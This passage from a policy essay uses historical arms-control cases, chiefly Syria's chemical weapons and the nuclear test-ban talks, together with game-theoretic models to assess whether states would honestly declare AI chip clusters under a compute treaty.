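Syria is the most recent case, and inspectors are still working on it. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month. It agreed to reveal and hand over its stockpile because Russia and the United States pressed it to and because it wanted to avoid American air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

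During its civil war, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. Inspectors from the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the inspectors recorded 26 problems with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. Meanwhile the government went on using chemical weapons. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, but Syria did nothing.

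The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had done so to a member, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* reports. The suspension came almost eight years after Syria's incomplete declaration. The United States had bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks, not to omissions from the declaration.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors in. They had information on more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 of them and thought that Syria might have been required to declare at least four. If that rate held for the rest, Assad's government would have omitted about 20 sites, though the inspectors hadn't finished studying those they had visited.

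In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The United Nations disarmament chief told the Security Council that the munitions included types used at Ghouta. Syria's new government declared 42 aerial bombs and destroyed them. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW verified this in August, its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. That report comes from Syria's state news agency, but RTHK (2026) quotes a UN official confirming the destruction. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

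Even a government that wants to declare a secret program truthfully may not know what to declare. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW team leader, told the Security Council in March 2026 that Syria's new government had no institutional knowledge of Assad's chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*. In January, Syrian officials and inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Pieces that may have come from the cylinders turned up in a scrapyard. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. The bombing may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons.

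Russia disputed that Assad had hidden anything. At the March meeting, two months before the inspectors found the bombs, its delegate described the search as an attempt to accuse the former government on the West's behalf.

Assad seems to have wanted to avoid an American attack and still go on using chemical weapons against his opponents, so he gave up part of his stockpile and kept the rest. An agency that declared seven of its ten AI clusters would be doing much the same thing, and declaring that many might make others less likely to suspect that it had three more.

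### Why was South Africa different?

| Case | Value of the program to the state | Chance of being caught | Security of the government | Did rivals declare too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991 | Low | High, once inspectors had the plant's records | Foreign threat fading, power about to change hands | Its neighbors had no similar weapons to declare |
| North Korea, 1992 | High | Higher than it probably expected | Weak | South Korea was already under inspection |
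| Soviet biological program, 1975 | High, in the military's view | Low | Strong | The United States said it had stopped, with no inspections |
| Soviet arms, 1990 | High | Almost certain | Weakening | Yes |
| Syria, 2013 | High | Moderate | Fighting a civil war | No, Israel had signed the convention but not ratified it |

How much each state still valued its program fits the outcomes best. Of the five states, only South Africa no longer wanted its weapons, and only it gave a full account of them. This is discouraging for efforts to get states to declare AI clusters, because armies are finding more uses for their clusters every year.

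The chance of being caught seems to have affected how states cheated more than whether they tried. The Soviet Union lied about its biological weapons, which satellites could not count, but moved its tanks legally and more or less in the open. An AI treaty with good satellite coverage and weak rules might produce fewer false declarations and more legal workarounds, such as renaming a military cluster or moving it abroad.

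Governments that feel insecure may either give up secret weapons or keep them. South African leaders disarmed when they expected to lose power, while Assad feared losing power and kept his bombs. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed its inspectors to protect the regime even when it had no weapons left to hide. A government's choice may depend less on whether it feels safe than on whether it thinks the secret program keeps it safe.

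Reciprocity also seems to have done little to make states in this group declare honestly. NATO countries listed their own tanks in 1990, but the Soviet army still tried to keep as many of its tanks as it could off the list. South Africa differs from the other four states in several ways, though, so we can't tell from five cases which difference mattered most.

In all these cases, declaring meant losing some or all of the weapons. The MIRI draft would let an agency keep a declared cluster and use it for permitted work, so the agency would have less to lose by being honest. Under New START, the United States and Russia kept the missiles they declared, and their declarations proved much more accurate. An agency that wanted its cluster for a forbidden training run would still have about the same reason to hide it as Assad had to hide his weapons.

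### The cases nobody knows about

The table includes only false declarations that someone exposed or a government admitted. If a state hid a program and then quietly closed it, historians would count that state as honest. If 20 states hid programs and outsiders caught half of them, the public record would show ten violators, all of them caught. Concealment would seem to fail every time, even though it had worked for half of the states that tried it.

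Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures among the strongest nuclear monitoring systems that states have widely adopted. An earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Those failures eventually came to light, which gives some reason to think that major failures of the stronger systems would have too, but some may remain undiscovered.

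Some states have also declared secret programs honestly. India had denied having chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared about 1,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention and later destroyed them. Another member, widely understood to be South Korea, declared a stockpile on condition that the OPCW didn't name it, and had destroyed it by 2008. Both had hostile neighbors. Neither case attracted much attention, and a list of well-known violators makes compliance look rarer than it is.

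### Which lessons apply to chips?

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Chips are neither. Some of the ways in which outsiders learned the truth about weapons would therefore fail for an AI cluster:

| What exposed the program | Where it worked | Would it work for AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical traces | North Korea, and samples from buried barrels in Syria | No |
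| Satellite photographs | North Korea, the Urals | For large sites |
| Production records | South Africa | Yes, if sellers' records are complete |
| Defectors | Soviet biological program | Yes, but perhaps years late |
| Casualties | Sverdlovsk, Syria | Probably not |
| A new government opening its files | Russia, Syria | Yes, if the files survive |

The biggest disadvantage of inspecting AI clusters rather than nuclear sites is the lack of chemical traces. Inspectors can analyze plutonium to find out when it was separated, but a chip used for three months in an illegal training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasting. Unless monitoring equipment was running at the time, inspectors would have to rely on logs, which the owner can delete, or find a copy of the trained model. They could show that an agency had failed to declare a cluster without ever learning what the agency had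 used it for.

Purchase records could partly make up for this. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so no foreign seller could say how much it had. AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could compare the register with those factories' shipments, much as inspectors compared South Africa's declared uranium with what its plant could have produced. This would work less well for chips sold before the treaty, because the sales records are incomplete.

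Chips also have many legitimate uses, as did Biopreparat's equipment. Soviet officials could explain away almost anything a visitor saw, because a fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax. An agency caught with an undeclared server could similarly say it was used for payroll, whereas a hidden nuclear warhead has no innocent explanation. The low threshold in the MIRI draft deals with part of this problem, because failing to list a covered cluster is a violation whatever the cluster does. But the threshold doesn't help inspectors tell a careless omission from a deliberate one.

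AI chips lose value quickly, which makes hiding them less attractive. A state can store a bomb for decades, while a hidden cluster falls behind any rival that can keep buying newer hardware. But the quick loss of value also makes a slow inspectorate nearly useless. The OPCW resolved seven of 26 problems with Syria's declaration in 12 years, and few AI chips stay useful for that long. An agency could finish its secret project and scrap the chips while inspectors still had questions about them, then cooperate fully with the inquiry.

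Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties and argues that careful preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. One recommendation is to start with a limited system that states can quickly strengthen, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. But Baker is writing about training on thousands of specialized chips, and the clusters an agency could most easily leave undeclared are smaller.

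Starting with a weak system also gives agencies time to move chips beyond the treaty's reach, as the Soviet army did with weapons in 1990. Negotiators could limit this by asking each country to account for the chips it had bought in the years before the talks began, including any it had since sold, lent or sent abroad. An agency that had already moved 2,000 chips to a friendly country would then have to report the transfer or lie about it.

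## When do the gains from declaring outweigh the costs?

An agency that expected a treaty could send chips abroad, as the Soviet army sent its tanks east, or leave a few clusters out of its declaration. Either choice makes sense if the agency would lose more by declaring than it would gain. Coe and Vaynman base their theory of when that happens on the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that proof of compliance can also help an adversary.

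They tested the theory on weapons, so it applies to AI clusters only by analogy. The worked examples in this section use made-up numbers.

### A model of two rivals

Arms races cost both sides money, so rivals should prefer to agree on the outcome the race would produce and save the expense. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect any site. They built a mathematical model to work out why states refuse to allow this.

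In the model, one state (the builder) can develop a new weapon, and its rival (the monitor) wants to prevent that. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitor either acts against the builder, for example by attacking it, imposing sanctions or arming in response, or offers to settle their disputes on certain terms.
2. The builder chooses whether to let the monitor in, and then accepts or rejects the terms.
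3. If it accepts, the builder chooses whether to work on the weapon anyway. The work costs money and may fail.
4. The monitor may find out about the work. It has a better chance if the builder has let it in.

Letting inspectors in can be dangerous for the builder, because anything they learn beyond what they came to verify could leave it worse off in a later war or arms race.

A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. Coe and Vaynman write the condition for deterring cheating as an inequality. Without the discount they apply to future gains, it is:

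[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that the work succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the weapon's value to the builder, k is the cost of the work, and S is what the two states together save by having a deal. The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance. The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating.

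Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 4. The monitor has to detect at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts if the weapon is worth 30 to the builder, and at least 72 percent if it is worth 40. If the builder can't safely allow monitoring that would detect more than 60 percent, the two states can make a deal over the weapon worth 30 but not the one worth 40.

Without a deal, the builder keeps the monitor out even when the monitor already knows about the weapon. Coe and Vaynman's proofs show that the builder does this to protect its position in a future conflict, not to hide the work. An agency that turns inspectors away may likewise have no violation to hide.

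The model treats each government as a single actor, but agencies and their ministers are separate actors. It also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number wouldn't change their results, but that more would make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state might still face punishment. That could be a problem for AI monitoring, where nobody knows how common false alarms would be.

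### How the theory fits past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

| Subject of the talks | Could a rival check without inspectors? | Would inspections have been risky? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Nobody needed them | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
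| Long-range missiles, 1964 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Nobody needed them | SALT I |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Less so, after changes to the inspections | INF Treaty |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991–2003 | No | Yes, for Saddam Hussein's own safety | No lasting deal |

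Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to count, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspectors could tell the difference if they had enough access. But Britain wouldn't accept such inspections at home. Its navy minister worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

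In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their army was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass it but would hardly affect the balance of power. A president whose agencies objected to an AI register could ask whether they, too, were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

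These cases matter because their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But the evidence relies heavily on what officials said about their own motives, and officials who don't want a treaty have a reason to claim that inspections would endanger their country, whether or not they believe it.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes it to missiles becoming easier to recognize. In the early 1960s both superpowers launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads, but by the 1970s they kept missiles in underground silos and still launched spacecraft above ground. Both explanations could be true, and Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies. For AI, the first explanation suggests that governments could get better at finding clusters, and the second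 suggests that they could make military clusters look different from civilian ones.

### Where AI clusters fit

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and scored each on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely at technologies with low distinguishability, and they will see more secrets if integration is also high.

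| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and tanks: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this corner, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused. It was also unwilling to open its satellites to inspectors, who could have learned too much about its armed forces.

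Nuclear plants are equally ambiguous, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. States accepted inspectors there because a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for Moscow, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They repeat this judgment in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). There they call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed, because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

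That is a good argument against inspecting AI models, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a register of chips. Vaynman and Volpe didn't score AI clusters because they left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so any score for clusters is a judgment.

The MIRI draft ignores a cluster's purpose, which helps a register because inspectors don't have to work out whether the cluster is military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. Between the wars, the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban easily. The economic cost would have been enormous, though, and much higher than the cost of registering chips.

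AI clusters are close to the worst case for integration, because one cluster can do many kinds of secret work and an inspection may expose all of it.

Counting the chips at large sites is therefore closest to verifying limits on warships and tanks, where states reached agreements by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting inspectors. Checking what the chips are doing falls in the dead zone, because permitted and forbidden work can look alike from outside. Small clusters are also close to the dead zone, because they are hard to find.

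The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a possible model for a compromise. Coe and Vaynman point out that it allowed close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for an air strike. An AI treaty could similarly require close monitoring of large data centers and little more than a chip count from military bases. It would detect less, but perhaps no state would sign a stricter treaty.

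### Two decisions, with made-up numbers

An agency first decides whether to support a treaty and then, if its government signs, whether to declare each cluster. These decisions affect each other, as a simple example shows.

Let R be the value to the agency of seeing all of its rival's AI clusters, q the share that the rival would truly show, and C the cost of the agency's own exposure. The agency supports joining if:

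qR > C

Suppose an agency gains R = 10 if its rival shows everything and loses C = 6 by joining. The agency joins because it gains more than it loses. If the rival shows only half, the agency gains 5 and refuses. The break-even share is 60 percent.

Once its government has joined, the agency considers its last unlisted cluster. Let c be the cost of exposing that cluster, B the benefit of keeping it hidden, d the chance that someone detects it and P the penalty if they do. The agency declares the cluster if:

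c + (1 − d)B < dP

The left side is what the agency gives up by declaring, and the right side is the punishment it can expect if it doesn't. Solving for d shows that the agency declares if d is greater than (c + B) ÷ (B + P). With c = 2, B = 5 and P = 12, the threshold is 7 ÷ 17, or about 41 percent.

| Change from the basic case | c | B | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 12 | 41% |
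| The entry would reveal more | 4 | 5 | 12 | 53% |
| The hidden cluster is more useful | 2 | 15 | 12 | 63% |
| The penalty is half as large | 2 | 5 | 6 | 64% |
| The penalty is smaller than the cost of exposure | 2 | 5 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

In the bottom row, the agency would hide the cluster even if it were certain to be caught, because the penalty would harm it less than declaring would. The United States and China could be close to this situation under the MIRI draft, since each could veto a finding against itself.

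A 10 percent chance of detection each year compounds to about 41 percent over five years, so inspectors might eventually reach the basic threshold. By then, though, the agency would have used the cluster for years.

The chance of detection also depends on a cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the threshold falls, because small sites are hard to spot. An agency using this formula might well declare its large clusters and hide a small one.

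If the rival does the same, q falls, but not necessarily by much. Suppose the rival hides a fifth of its clusters by value. The agency still sees 80 percent, which is above its break-even share, so both sides would join and both would cheat a little. The treaty fails only if each side expects the other to hide a lot.

Inspections involve a transparency-security trade-off because they could raise q by making clusters harder to hide, but they would also raise C. If they increased q from 0.5 to 0.9 and C from 6 to 8, the agency would gain 9 at a cost of 8 and decide to join. If they increased C to 10 instead, it would still refuse, even though joining would let it see almost everything its rival had.

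The illustration leaves out access to chips, and it assumes that the people who benefit from R also bear C. The values would also differ between countries, since a country that is behind may mind exposure more than one that is ahead.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology doesn't always help, even though it catches more cheating. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this warning to AI, using the example of a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance.

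Daley describes a feedback loop:

1. A government fears that its rival will learn secrets from the monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. The rival is left less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty in the rival's capital use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks give away more secrets, which increases the original fear.

AI could speed this up. With a better model next year, the rival might use a list of dates and totals that looks harmless today to work out how often an agency trains new systems. Since the rival can store the data, the agency has to worry about analysis that isn't possible yet.

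The talks on banning nuclear tests are Daley's main example. In the early 1960s seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The talks turned into an argument about how many visits to allow each year.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Still wanted inspections | None |
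| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if the treaty left out underground tests | None |

TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that in 1961 the Soviet government said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Soviet officials also came away from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

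Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) offered to accept reasonable precautions against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. Kennedy promised not to use the inspections to gather other information, and said he didn't fully understand why they caused Khrushchev such difficulty. But on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August left out underground tests.

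Science couldn't have settled whether three or seven inspections a year was the right number. Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a bomb. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 10 percent chance of visiting the right place with seven inspections, and about 4 percent with three. Real inspectors would have chosen better, but someone still had to decide how much risk was tolerable. Daley argues that each government made a political judgment, and that governments would do the same with AI, where someone will always be able to describe a training run that the monitors would miss.

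Daley's remedy is "filterability". The equipment itself should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what left the building, because a promise like Kennedy's isn't enough. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants joint tests before governments harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades on such tests before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions, a pace far too slow for AI.

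The loop is plausible but not inevitable. Satellites improved enormously between 1964 and 1972, and that seems to have helped arms control. A satellite can photograph a missile silo whether or not its owner has signed a treaty, so signing reveals nothing extra. The loop mainly threatens monitoring that needs the owner's cooperation, such as power meters and inspectors. The negotiators of the INF Treaty also escaped it, by accepting that they would miss some violations.

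### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Harack and colleagues, who are among the optimists, think that states could verify rules for AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. States would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a data center that both sides trusted. Harack and colleagues expect verification to be far harder for AI in mobile weapons.

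Skeptics of verification are often thinking of AI models rather than hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can compare physical measurements with objective standards, whereas nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will do harm. That is true of models, but chips and electricity can be physically measured. Much of the disagreement disappears if a treaty only has to count and monitor hardware.

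In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues more broadly that treaties between the United States and Russia or China can't produce anything useful, however well they are monitored, because the United States wants to preserve the current world order and the other two want to overturn it. The essay is about nuclear weapons, but the argument would apply equally to AI. Coe and Vaynman would reply that rivals don't need to share goals or trust each other if monitoring lets each see the other cheating in time to respond. The Soviet Union and the United States had incompatible aims in 1987 and still scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, although Russia later violated that treaty.

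The hardest disagreement is over what an AI lead would be worth. Daley thinks a warning agreement makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the side in the lead expected this, it wouldn't join however good the monitoring was, because joining would give its rival time to catch up.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI lead would be so decisive. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with far superior AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. An attack to disarm the rival would have to work the first time, without a realistic test. The rival could keep its command systems off any network, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right,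 the leading state gives up less by declaring. A lead could still bring great wealth, or power over countries without nuclear weapons.

Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that what leaders believe may matter more than whether Fearon is right. He recommends that whichever country is ahead avoid overselling what advanced AI could do for its military. Companies that want investors, however, have a strong incentive to oversell AI.

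In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would be possible even over a decisive weapon if monitoring exposed no other secrets. If the monitoring were perfect and the builder broke the deal, its rival would know at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a treaty. Neither side would be worse off for having signed, and both would have saved money in the meantime.

This depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. In the model, both sides know how much the weapon is worth, and the rival can offer enough to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose American leaders thought their AI lead would win them 90 percent of what the two countries dispute, while Chinese leaders thought it would win them 30 percent. China would have no reason to offer what the United States wanted, and it isn't clear what China could offer.

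A decisive lead would also make cheating more tempting. In the illustration, if the benefit of hiding a cluster rose from 5 to 50, the chance of detection needed to deter the agency would rise from 41 to 84 percent. Monitoring that good would probably have to be very intrusive.

Believing that a small lead wins everything is enough to make someone skeptical of AI arms control, but it isn't the only reason for skepticism. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading countries to reach each milestone at about the same time, and they still think arms control is unworkable because of the secrets inspectors would see. Better monitoring equipment could in principle change their conclusion, but it couldn't change the mind of a leading country convinced that it was about to win for good.

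American officials haven't clearly taken either view. Cankaya and colleagues note that when an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer sounds more like a worry about q, the share of the rival's activity that a treaty would reveal, than a refusal to give up a lead on any terms.

This argument is mostly about the largest clusters, which could train the most advanced models. A cluster of 300 chips that sorts intercepted messages won't decide an AI race unless algorithms improve a great deal, so its owner's choice depends much more on the harm exposure would do and the risk of being caught.
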